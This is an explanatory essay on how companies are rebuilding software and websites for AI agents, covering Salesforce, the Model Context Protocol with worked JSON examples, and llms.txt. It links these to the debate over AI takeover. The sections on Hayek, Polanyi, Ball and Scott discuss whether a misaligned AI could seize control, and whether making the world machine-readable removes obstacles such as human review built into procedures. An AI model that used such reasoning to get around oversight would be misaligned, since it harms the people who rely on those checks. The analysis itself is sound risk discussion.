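# Rebuilding software and websites for AI agents, and what it means for AI takeover

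## Why dispersed knowledge is said to block an AI takeover, and what legibility is

Since 2024 companies have been rebuilding software and websites so that AI agents can use them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, reading information and taking actions in software. For example, on 15 April 2026 Salesforce, an American company whose software stores other businesses' customer records, announced Headless 360, a set of new ways to use its product without a browser (Salesforce, 2026). For 25 years service representatives had updated a customer's case by opening a console, clicking into the case and changing its status by hand. An agent can now make the same change by sending a message to Salesforce's servers. Salesforce says the project began with a decision two and a half years earlier to "rebuild Salesforce for agents".

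The console is a human interface, the screens, pages, buttons and forms through which people use software. The message travels through an API, or application programming interface, a defined way for one program to ask another for data or for an action. Programmers have used APIs for decades. An agent interface is a broader category that covers any file, protocol, API or page annotation somebody makes so that AI agents can read or operate a service. Salesforce's agent interface includes APIs, typed commands and more than 60 tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications find and use outside tools and data. An agent that has only the human interface must read the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Language models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and their makers usually charge by the token, so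 reading a page full of menus can cost more than reading a short reply from an API.

Salesforce also argues that a bare database would not show an agent that a customer has an unresolved complaint and a contract up for renewal in 30 days, or that the employee who manages the account has a personal connection to the customer's finance chief. The company says this context "took years to accumulate" and that agents can now reach it. It says they can also work within the approval chains and odd special-case rules that somebody built years ago and the legal department still relies on. This is a sales pitch, and an agent will find the personal connection only if an employee has recorded it. Still, Salesforce is offering agents the kind of local, slowly gathered knowledge that outsiders normally lack.

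In the debate over AI risk, a takeover means that an AI system or a group of them gains control over the world that people cannot reverse. According to one argument against takeover, no AI system, however intelligent, could gather the scattered and unwritten knowledge the world depends on. It therefore matters whether a takeover would need the world to be readable by machines, and whether people are already making it so.

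### Knowledge that no one holds, and knowledge that no one can tell

The argument comes from a debate about socialism. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan a whole economy or many people should each plan their own part of it. He granted that if someone had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But he argued that these facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate individuals, so an economist who assumes they are "given" to a single mind has assumed the problem away.

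Hayek's argument concerns knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge, the best of which a well-chosen panel of experts might command. A shipper earns a living by filling tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route, that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent deals almost wholly in temporary opportunities. Somebody in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle, or that a colleague has a skill nobody is using. Such knowledge quickly goes out of date, because goods keep flowing only if people make new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. It is also lost in statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that a central planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

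The people on the spot still have to coordinate their decisions, and Hayek argues that prices let them do this. Suppose tin becomes scarce because somebody has found a new use for it or because a mine has closed. Users of tin don't need to know the reason. They see that it costs more and use less of it or switch to substitutes, and the adjustment spreads through the economy, though hardly anyone knows what caused it.

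This second half of Hayek's argument weakens the first half as an obstacle to AI. Hayek was arguing against an authority that directs everything by command. A buyer in a market needs to know far less, and an AI system with a bank account could use the price of tin as well as a tinsmith can. The shipper's knowledge isn't hard to put into words either. An empty hold, a port and a sailing date would fit in one row of a database, and an agent that could look up the row would have the particular fact rather than a statistical summary. In 1945 such facts stayed local in good part because they were hard to pass on in time.

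Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described knowledge that resists transfer for a deeper reason, which is that the people who use it cannot fully put it into words. This is called tacit knowledge. As Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who can keep their balance without being able to say how, even if their theory of it is entirely wrong. Polanyi argued that in any skilled act we attend to the whole and only rely on the parts. If we turn our full attention to the parts, the performance breaks down, as it does for a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball.

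Recognition works the same way. The British police of Polanyi's day assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the finished picture could serve only as one clue among several. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but can't use the list until they have practised applying it to patients.

Polanyi considered the objection that teachers pass skills on and so must be able to put them into words. He replied that instructions succeed only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out and discovers something the teacher was unable to say. Studying a skilled worker's movements can identify some parts of a skill and so reduce its tacit share, but the learner must still find the knack of putting the parts together. This shows that nobody can acquire a skill by reading alone, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire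 one by other means. Apprentices regularly learn through practice what nobody can tell them, and software has learned to recognise faces from examples although no one could write down the rules.

Secret knowledge differs from both dispersed and tacit knowledge because its holder could share it, and has often written it down, but has a reason not to. According to Ball's *2023*, an essay on AI risk, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, holds information that Taiwanese law forbids anyone to make public. Faster reporting can gather dispersed facts such as the empty hold, and practice can pass on a tacit skill such as diagnosis, but others can get a trade secret only through permission, theft, a leak or independent discovery. An API is plainly suited to reporting facts like the empty hold, but it is much less obvious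 how one could help with a skill like diagnosis.

### Ball's argument that a takeover would fail

Dean Ball, a former senior adviser on AI in the Trump White House, writes on AI policy. The essay appeared in 2026. Its title refers to the year in which Ball worked out the position, and its subtitle is *Or, Why I am Not a Doomer*, "doomer" being slang for a person who expects AI to destroy humanity. Ball strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade, but argues that intelligence, defined in the essay as the ability to extract patterns from observed data, can do much less than its admirers suppose.

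Ball's reason is that intelligence is different from knowledge. He writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he is, but would get a lower mark in a modern biology or physics exam. He also doubts that a baby certain to grow up with an IQ of 1000, if raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would go on to invent all of modern science, because first principles explain only so much. Ball is arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that a superintelligent system would kill everyone. By Ball's account, Yudkowsky has claimed that such a system could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple, and might devise a genetic sequence from which to build molecular machines and so take over the world. Ball says that anyone who believed an AI could master molecular engineering overnight would be right to want AI development banned.

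Some questions also have no shortcut. If a dry planet with mountains were about to acquire an atmosphere and rain, Ball argues, even a superintelligent AI could not compute exactly where every river, lake and sea would lie in 50 years any sooner than the planet itself produced them. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility, and Ball expects to find it wherever somebody disturbs a complex system such as a cell, an ecosystem or an economy. People build better models of such systems mostly by trying things out, in experiments or in new businesses, and these trials take time and often money however clever the experimenter is.

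Ball's TSMC example depends less on the firm's legal secrets than on know-how that nobody can write down and no single employee has. The employees hold it collectively, so an outsider could not copy it by reading the firm's files or, presumably, by hiring away one engineer. Ball calls this a restatement of Hayek's problem, but it is a harder case. Hayek's shipper could tell a stranger about the empty hold in one sentence, while the engineers cannot put their know-how into words, which adds Polanyi's difficulty to Hayek's. Prices let Hayek's tin users act on knowledge they lacked, but they do not coordinate the steps inside a chip plant. They do allow an outsider to buy the finished chips, as long as the plant runs and its owners are willing to sell.

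Ball argues from these points that even a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, would fail if it tried to seize the world with no safeguards in its way. Too many of the steps would require capital or involve complex systems that even a superintelligence could not predict well. The system would also need obscure and deliberately hidden knowledge that it could not work out from first principles, and it would keep running into procedures with human oversight built into them. Ball does not claim that any one of these four obstacles would stop it, but concludes that together they make an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction "highly unlikely", rather than impossible. Ball separately accepts that people may misuse AI with catastrophic results.

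An argument from combined obstacles is strongest when the obstacles are independent, so that overcoming one doesn't remove the others. Ball's obstacles may not be independent, since money buys expertise and access. When a company moves a procedure from a screen to an agent interface, it opens its records to machines, and the same change may remove the employee who used to look at each case before clicking. Critics also object, in *What if superintelligence is just weak*, that an AI would need only to be better than people, not all-knowing.

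Ball and Hayek also both assume that a would-be controller must learn about a world that stays as it is. Rulers have often changed the world instead, to make it easier to know.

### Legibility and the German forest

The political scientist James C. Scott called something legible if it is arranged so that a distant party can read it, compare it and act on it. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV so that the king could review the condition of the whole realm in an hour from his own office. The king could not have done this with the information that villagers used among themselves. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), explains that local names for people and places are precise and economical for locals who already know the area, while official names let a "stranger" identify a person or place without doubt across many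 localities.

Measures differed in the same way. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) recounts that people in Ireland described a small farm as a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows", from which a family living on milk and potatoes could judge whether it would feed them. The acreage would have been of little use to them; Scott compares it to telling a scholar that he has bought six kilograms of books. Acreage is more useful to a tax office, which can add up acres from a thousand villages but can't use descriptions based on cows.

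Scott's fullest example is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The state saw its forests chiefly as a source of revenue, and wood was running short. Until then, foresters had divided a forest into roughly equal plots, one for each year the trees took to mature, and felled one plot a year. But the maps were poor and the most valuable trees were unevenly distributed, so yields were too erratic for financial planning.

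To measure forests more exactly, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk abreast through a surveyed sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each man had started with a known number of nails, so subtracting those left over gave a count of the trees of each size. From the plot the foresters could then calculate the timber in the entire forest and, at assumed prices, the revenue. Mathematicians later used the geometry of the cone to work out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and checked their figures against real trees. With the resulting tables of size and age, a forester could estimate a forest's stock, growth and yield. The tables could cover a whole forest because they recorded only its commercial wood.

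After describing the forest, the foresters planted one to fit the description. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows over large tracts. The standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, had begun as an abstraction for calculation, and now they were growing real trees to match it. Work crews with little skill or experience could manage the new forest by following a few written rules. At the limit, Scott writes, nobody would need to see the forest, because the tables and maps in the forester's office would be enough to read it.

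The villagers lost most by the change. They had taken fodder, fruit, bedding, kindling and medicines from the old woods, which were about three-quarters broadleaf, and the spruce and pine that replaced them supplied little of this. The state profited so much from the first planting of Norway spruce that few people thought of going back to mixed woods, and because a crop could take eighty years to mature, this success lasted a long time. The second planting did worse, and Scott quotes a forester's estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. On this account, the first crop had drawn on soil that the old forest had built up. Clearing away the dead wood had thinned that soil, and rows of identical trees were vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialise in spruce. Foresters later hung nest boxes for birds that had once used hollow trees,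 and brought in ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended. Scott also applies the German word *Waldsterben*, forest death, to the worst cases, but the word became famous through the alarm over air pollution in the 1980s, so that part of the story needs more caution than the fall in yields.

Scott uses the forest as a parable about states, but it also bears on the knowledge objection. A planner who cannot read the world can change it until it is readable. The foresters never learned what the villagers knew, such as that elm leaves would feed cattle when hay was expensive. They arranged the forest so that they did not need that knowledge for their own purpose. This gets around Hayek's problem without collecting all the scattered knowledge in one place, a possibility Ball's essay does not consider. But fires and storms spoiled the rows, villagers went on grazing animals and taking firewood,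 and the forest never fitted the plan exactly. The knowledge left out of the tables also turned out to matter, though the damage took about a century to show clearly. Whether a delay of that kind would hamper an AI system depends on its goal, because keeping chip plants and power grids running afterwards is a different task from seizing control.

*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a June 2024 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, applies Scott's idea to software. Software represents a neighbourhood café as a menu, a list of reservation options and a hundred five-star ratings. Businesses have begun to adapt to this, and some restaurants have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to suit the search function in mapping apps. The essay is pessimistic about where this leads because it holds that rigid systems cannot cope with a messy world. It also raises a worry that Scott's foresters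 did not have. People now leave it to technology to make things legible, and the result may be readable to some other party or machine but not to the person in charge.

The restaurant owner chose that name, whereas in nearly all of Scott's history, states imposed legibility. Introducing uniform measures and land maps took long, costly campaigns against determined resistance from local lords and the general population, and taxpayers who disliked what the assessors wanted fled, cheated or revolted. Salesforce rebuilt its product for agents because it expected customers to pay for it, not because a government ordered it to. This is voluntary legibility, the kind that people create for their own reasons. Owners who volunteer don't put up the resistance that slowed the land surveyors, but they can decide what to show, to whom and for how long. A peasant could do that with the tax assessor only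 by hiding things.

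## How the Model Context Protocol lets an agent use a service

An owner who wants agents to use a service must still decide which agents to support. Suppose there are 10 AI applications and 100 services, and each application uses its own format for information. Programmers may need to write as many as 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors, each translating between one application and one service, and an eleventh application would require another 100. If everyone adopts the same format, each application and each service needs just one piece of software to support it. That makes 10 + 100 = 110 pieces of software, and an eleventh application adds one.

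Until late 2024, developers mostly wrote a separate connector for each pair of AI application and service. David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called this the n×m integration problem. According to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, several AI companies had tried their own plug-ins and extensions without much success, and connectors often broke at the next model update. Anthropic's engineers kept reinventing the same ways of requesting data and running operations, so Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers turned those patterns into the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic published it on 25 November 2024 for anyone to build on.

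### One request, step by step

Suppose a public library wants agents to be able to search its catalogue and reserve its books, and a member asks the AI assistant on her laptop to get *Middlemarch*. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the assistant the host. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to manage its connection to each server. A server is the program through which the library offers its service. The library's server runs on the web, but a server can also run on the user's own computer, for example to open files there. The language model only reads and writes text, and the host handles everything else, including contact with the library.

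Once somebody has given the assistant the server's address, the client asks what the library offers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The message is in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled values. It requests a list of tools, a tool being one operation that a service offers to an agent. Every request must carry the two entries under `_meta`, which give the version of the protocol and the client's abilities. "Elicitation" means that this assistant can put questions to its user. The library's server replies:

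```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "search_catalogue",
        "description": "Find books by title, author or subject. Returns each book's ID and where copies are on the shelf.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "query": { "type": "string" }
          },
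          "required": ["query"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "reserve_book",
        "description": "Hold a copy for the signed-in member for seven days. Needs a book ID from search_catalogue.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "book_id": { "type": "string" },
            "branch": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["book_id", "branch"]
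        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The schema specifies which fields a message must contain and the type of each one, so a reservation without a branch would be invalid here. The last two fields let the client keep the list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) and let shared systems between the client and the server store it for other users.

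Now the model has to choose. The host puts the tool definitions into the text that the model reads, next to the member's request. No rule in the protocol connects "get hold of *Middlemarch*" with either tool. The model makes the connection by reading, much as a visitor would with a notice at the front desk, and it learns from the second description that it must search before it can reserve. It writes out a call to `search_catalogue`, which the host intercepts and sends to the library:

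```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_catalogue",
    "arguments": { "query": "Middlemarch" },
    "_meta": { … }
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Middlemarch, George Eliot. ID bk_4471. Central: 1 copy on the shelf. Harbour: on loan."
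      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this result to the model's working text. The model now has the book's ID and knows where the copy is, so it calls `reserve_book` with `bk_4471` and `Central`. A reservation takes the book away from other readers, and this library wants the member's agreement first. Its server therefore answers the call with a question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
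  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Reserve Middlemarch at Central for seven days?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "agreed": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["agreed"]
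          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The assistant shows the member the question. When she agrees, the client sends the original call again under a new number, with her answer attached:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "reserve_book",
    "arguments": { "book_id": "bk_4471", "branch": "Central" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "agreed": true } }
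    },
    "_meta": { … }
  }
}
```

The server makes the reservation and returns an ordinary result, and the model tells the member that she can collect the book.

The library, not the protocol, required that she be asked. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these messages, states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement, so an application that lets its agent act without asking can still comply.

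The server can also explain a mistake in text, so that the model can read the explanation and try again. If the model had asked for a branch called Main, the server could have returned a result marked as an error, with the text "There is no Main branch. Choose Central or Harbour." The protocol has a separate kind of error for faults in the request itself, such as naming a tool that does not exist, because a model is less likely to be able to fix those.

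A result can include both text and structured data, which a program can check against a schema. The Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that having both forms has confused developers, and that their software now handles them in different ways. The 110 pieces of software in the opening calculation therefore do not all work together perfectly.

Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompts. Resources are data for the model to read, such as the library's lending rules or opening hours. Prompts are reusable templates for a conversation. For instance, a prompt for helping a reading group choose its next book might have blanks for the group's size and tastes. The model decides when to call a tool, whereas the application normally decides which resources to load and the user decides when to start a prompt.

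### What a description adds to an ordinary API

The library may well have an API already. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports a survey of nearly 100 technical leaders, in which 58 percent of those who built MCP servers were wrapping them around existing APIs. In those cases the operations stay the same, but an agent reads the instructions for using them instead of a programmer.

With an ordinary API, a programmer reads the documentation and writes code that can only send particular fields to a particular address. If the next town's library uses different field names, the programmer has to write more code. An MCP server provides its documentation along with the service, and a model reads it at the time of use. The assistant in the example can therefore use an unfamiliar library, even though the company that built the assistant wrote no code for libraries. If the library adds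 a `renew_loan` tool tomorrow, the assistant will find it when it next fetches the list.

The server's author takes on much of the work and has to write down what a librarian would tell a newcomer. For example, the specification advises that if a server deletes abandoned shopping baskets after 24 hours, its author should say so in the description of the tool that creates a basket, so that the model can take it into account. An agent that asks about *Middlemarch* learns what is on the shelf at that moment, which is the same kind of fact as Hayek's empty hold. But it learns only what the library has built a tool to report, and if the author forgets to mention a rule, the model won't know it.

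A capable agent can often manage without MCP. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* that he lost interest in the protocol once it became clear that an agent with a command line and a program for fetching web addresses could do most of the same things more flexibly. He came back to it in July 2026. He argues that an agent with a command line and internet access is risky and that only a strong model can use them well, while MCP tools are easier to audit and simple enough for small models that run on a laptop. On this view, the protocol matters more for making services easier for weaker agents to use, and agents easier for owners to monitor, than for extending what the strongest agents can reach.

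### What the descriptions cost

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and this limit is called its context window. The user's request, the results of earlier calls and the definition of every tool the host has loaded must all fit within it. The definitions go in first, before any work starts.

Suppose an average tool definition takes 250 tokens and the context window holds 200,000. Nordic APIs cites an analysis of 1,400 servers in which the median server had five tools. The survey of technical leaders found that most users had set up between two and seven servers. Token use then grows as follows.

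| Set-up | Tools | Tokens for definitions | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library alone | 2 | 500 | 0.25% |
| Five typical servers | 25 | 6,250 | about 3% |
| One large business product | 60 | 15,000 | 7.5% |
| 120 typical servers | 600 | 150,000 | 75% |

The ordinary user in the second row has little to worry about. For the general-purpose agent in the last row, meant to handle any request from a large company, definitions fill three quarters of the window before it reads the first question. Real cases fall in between. One developer found that definitions took up 32,600 tokens, or 16.3 percent of a 200,000-token window, before any meaningful conversation had begun. An agent also resends its working text to the model at every step, so over 20 steps the agent in the last row sends three million tokens of definitions. Model companies can store the opening part of a text and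 reuse it, but only while it stays exactly the same, so the specification recommends that servers list their tools in the same order each time.

Besides costing money, loading every definition slows the model down and makes it perform worse, according to the Model Context Protocol guidance for client developers. The guidance recommends progressive discovery once definitions take up more than a set share of the context window, for example 1 to 5 percent, which is between 8 and 40 tools on the assumptions above. With progressive discovery, the host still fetches all the definitions but keeps them out of the window, and gives the model one small tool for searching them. The model might search for "reserve a library book", get back a few names with brief descriptions, load the full definition of `reserve_book` and then call it. The search can match keywords or meanings, or the host can have a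 smaller, cheaper model pick the tools. In the guidance's example, this reduces the definitions the model loads from about 150,000 tokens to about 2,000.

However, the search adds a step, which takes time. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, describes how the streaming service Prime Video sorted tools into categories. It notes that agents have trouble picking the right tool when definitions overlap or the number of categories grows. If an agent needs certain tools in every session, loading them at the start probably makes more sense.

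A second remedy, "code mode", reduces the tokens used by results as well as by definitions. Suppose the member wants to know which of the 40 books on a reading list are on the shelf. If the model calls `search_catalogue` 40 times, it has to read 40 results. In code mode, the model instead writes a short script that runs the searches in a loop and keeps only the available titles. The script runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no network access of its own, and the host passes each of its calls on to the library. The model reads only the final list. In the guidance's example, a task uses more than 100,000 tokens when every result passes through the model, while code mode uses about 200 for the script and about 15 for a summary.

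Such figures come from examples that suit the method. In Anthropic's best-known example, a transfer from Google Drive to Salesforce, token use fell from 150,000 to 2,000, a saving of 98.7 percent. The makers of a code-mode product measured a smaller but still large saving of 58 percent across 12 tasks on the payments service Stripe. The application's developer also has to build and secure the sandbox and keep checking each call the script makes, because a user who approves a script has not approved everything it does.

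### From one laptop to any server

The protocol's designers first had a much smaller setting in mind. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes the first working version, in which Anthropic's desktop application started each server as a program on the user's computer and exchanged messages with it directly. Because each connection linked one application to one program on the same machine, it was easy to keep the connection open and keep track of earlier messages.

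Then companies began to run servers on the web for many users at once. The fourth version, released on the protocol's first anniversary, added features for this kind of work. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) presents an experimental feature called tasks, for jobs that run for minutes or hours. The client can check on a job and collect the result later. The version also lets a server send a user to a web page to enter a password or pay, so that the assistant never sees the details. Developers can add optional extensions without changing the core of the protocol.

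But the November 2025 version still relied on sessions. A client had to open a session by sending an `initialize` message. The server replied with a session number, which the client had to include in every later request. Suppose the library ran three identical machines to cope with demand. If the first machine opened the session, the other two had no record of it. The library had to either send every later request from the member's client to the first machine or maintain a record of sessions that all three could read. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), both solutions cost money and made it harder to add or remove machines as traffic changed.

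The version of 28 July 2026 removed the introduction and the session number. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's abilities. This makes the protocol stateless, meaning that a server can handle any request without information from earlier ones. The member's search can therefore go to the library's first machine and her reservation to the third. A client can send an optional `server/discover` message to find out in advance which versions and features a server supports.

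Questions to the user changed in the same way. A server that needed a confirmation used to hold a connection open while it waited. Now it returns the question, as the library did, and keeps no record of the call while it waits for the client to send it again with the answer. The server can include data it will need later in the reply, and the client must return that data without reading it. A server may ask questions only while it is handling a request, so an assistant's user never gets one unprompted.

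The library still has to store its reservations, because only the conversation is stateless. If the member wants to gather several books before she confirms, a tool can create a basket and return an identifier for it, which the model includes in each later call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate reports that this often works better than the old sessions, because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools. However, the model has to copy the identifier correctly.

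Under the older rules, a client could resume an interrupted reply. Now it must send the whole request again as a new one. If the connection fails just after the library has reserved the book, the second request could reserve another copy, unless the library's programmers have guarded against it.

The July release also deprecated several features, which means that they still work but new software should not adopt them:

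- Roots, by which a client told a server which folders to work in. A client can now pass folders as ordinary inputs to a tool.
- Sampling, by which a server borrowed the language model of the application that had called it. The November 2025 release had just extended this feature so that servers could run small agents of their own. Eight months later the maintainers advised developers to connect to a model company directly.
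- Logging, by which a server sent diagnostic messages to the client. Standard logging software does the same job.
- An older method of sending messages over the web, and one way for clients to register with login systems.

The maintainers also moved tasks out of the core and into an extension. Another official extension, MCP Apps, adds back an interface for people. The library could use it to show the member a map of its shelves inside the assistant's window, and anything she clicked there would go through the same checks as a call from the model.

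The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement promises that deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months. Developers had reason to want that promise because the July version broke software that depended on session numbers.

### Who decides what the protocol becomes

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. The fund had 305 member organisations by October 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

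The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but not on what goes into the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement states that the people who ran the project before the gift would keep running it, under rules they had adopted earlier that year. Anyone can write a proposal. Working groups discuss it, and a small group of core maintainers, including engineers from competing companies, accepts or rejects it. Soria Parra, who helped create the protocol at Anthropic, remains one of its two lead maintainers.

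Neither the board nor the maintainers could switch MCP off, because messages pass between a client and a server without going through the foundation. To stop serving agents, the library has to shut down its own server or refuse their requests.

The July version was still current in early December 2026. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), the protocol's two lead maintainers, announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that new versions will normally appear each March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027. In the last month before a release, the core maintainers will accept only critical fixes, and a proposal that isn't ready will wait for a later version. Later in November, the lead maintainers marked the protocol's second birthday and reported more than 2,500 contributors in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

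Some current work fills obvious gaps in the protocol. Moving a file between an assistant and a service is still awkward, and *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) describes an early extension for it. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) includes plans for a standard way for servers to recognise an agent that acts for somebody who isn't present, since the current rules assume a person approving access in a browser. A working group is also designing "server cards", short descriptions that a service would publish at a fixed place on its website. An agent that came across the library's site could read its card to learn what the library's server offers before connecting to it.

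## How websites are being changed for agents that read and buy

An agent can call the library's tools only if the library has built a server for them. Otherwise, it has to fetch the same web page a person would to find the opening hours. The page arrives as HTML, the code that a browser turns into text, menus and pictures, and the hours may be a tiny part of it. The agent's user pays for the tokens needed to read the whole page.

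Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed a remedy in September 2024. In *The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024), he suggests that site owners publish a text file, llms.txt, that lists their most useful pages for language models. The library's file might look like this:

```markdown
# Town Library

> Public library with two branches, Central and Harbour. Free to join for anyone who lives in the town.

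Harbour closes early in August. Check the hours page before sending anyone there.

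## Using the library

- [Opening hours](https://library.example/hours.md): Both branches, with holidays
- [Joining](https://library.example/join.md): Who can join and what to bring

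## Optional

- [History](https://library.example/history.md): How Central got its clock tower
```

The file is written in Markdown, plain text with a few marks for headings and links, which both people and models read easily. Howard requires only the title, so the summary, notes and lists of links are optional. An agent reads the file, picks the links relevant to its question and fetches only those pages, much as progressive discovery lets it load only the tools it needs. As with a tool's description, the file includes the remark about August only if a librarian thought to add it.

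The links end in `.md` because they lead to Markdown copies of the library's pages, without the menus and advertisements. Howard recommends making such a copy of any page that an agent might need. Some site owners also publish llms-full.txt, which contains the text of the pages instead of links to them. For example, llmtxt.info's *full corpus* puts the core content of a small reference site into one file so that a model can read it all at once. The full text of a large site would not fit in a context window.

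Howard revised the proposal on 10 August 2026, mainly to make the files easier to find. Under the first version, an agent had to guess that a site had an llms.txt file and ask for it. Now a page can include links, invisible to human visitors, to the llms.txt file that covers it and to its own Markdown copy. *Changes* (2026), Howard's account of the revision, says that users had asked for this more often than for anything else. Under the new version, if a site has several llms.txt files, each covers the pages under its own path and the most specific one applies, so a university department can describe its own pages without waiting for the university to describe the rest. The "Optional" heading is now only a hint. In 2024 Howard had offered a program that combined the linked pages into one long text and could leave out the "Optional" section, but agents now choose which pages to open.

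The name llms.txt resembles robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, where they may go. But crawlers don't have to look in llms.txt for bans, and, as specification.website's */llms.txt* points out, listing a page there or leaving it out does not change who can access it. Many owners seem to confuse the two files. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web, requested llms.txt and llms-full.txt files from millions of sites for *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), and 136,578 of the replies contained a robots.txt file instead. In 32 genuine llms.txt files, the owner had written that Common Crawl's crawler was not welcome. The researchers could check robots.txt on 31 of those sites, and none of them blocked the crawler there.

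### Who publishes llms.txt, and who reads it

The largest study of whether llms.txt files are read is *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026), which used data from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software. It covered all 137,210 domains that used Ahrefs' traffic software and had visitors in May 2026. About 38,000 of them (28 percent) published an llms.txt file, and 97 percent of those files got no requests that month.

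The remaining files, on about 1,100 domains, got about 22,000 requests. Bots sent 96 percent of these, but bots from named AI tools sent only 19.5 percent, or about 4,300, which is one AI request a month for every nine files published. Tools that audit websites for search marketing sent more requests than all the AI tools combined. Another 12 percent of requests came from tools that check or study llms.txt files or score sites on their readiness for AI.

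More than half of the AI requests came from agents and the services that support them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fetched the files more often than any AI search engine or chat assistant did. This fits Howard's statement that agents use llms.txt most for software documentation. It also fits the view of Google's John Mueller, quoted by Linehan, that the file is a "temporary crutch" that might save coding tools some tokens. Google gives website owners inconsistent advice. It says in its guide to AI search that they don't need the file, but its Chrome team has built a check for it into Lighthouse, a program that tests websites.

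A request doesn't prove that a model read the file or acted on it, so even 4,300 may be too high. No AI bot in the study requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist. From this, Linehan infers that AI tools fetch the file only when a link, an index or a user points them to it. In May, site owners did not yet have the links that Howard introduced in August, so some of the files may have gone unread because nothing pointed to them. A repeat of the study would show how much the links help.

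Estimates of how many sites publish the file differ by a factor of more than 5,000:

| Estimate | Sites in the sample | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Sistrix, quoted by Common Crawl | "All websites" | Under 0.005% |
| Web Almanac, quoted by Common Crawl | Its 2025 survey | About 2% |
| Rankability, September 2026 | The 10,000 domains at the top of a popularity ranking | 8.3% |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | A random sample of sites its crawler could reach | 11.72% |
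| Linehan, May 2026 | 137,210 domains using Ahrefs software | 28% |

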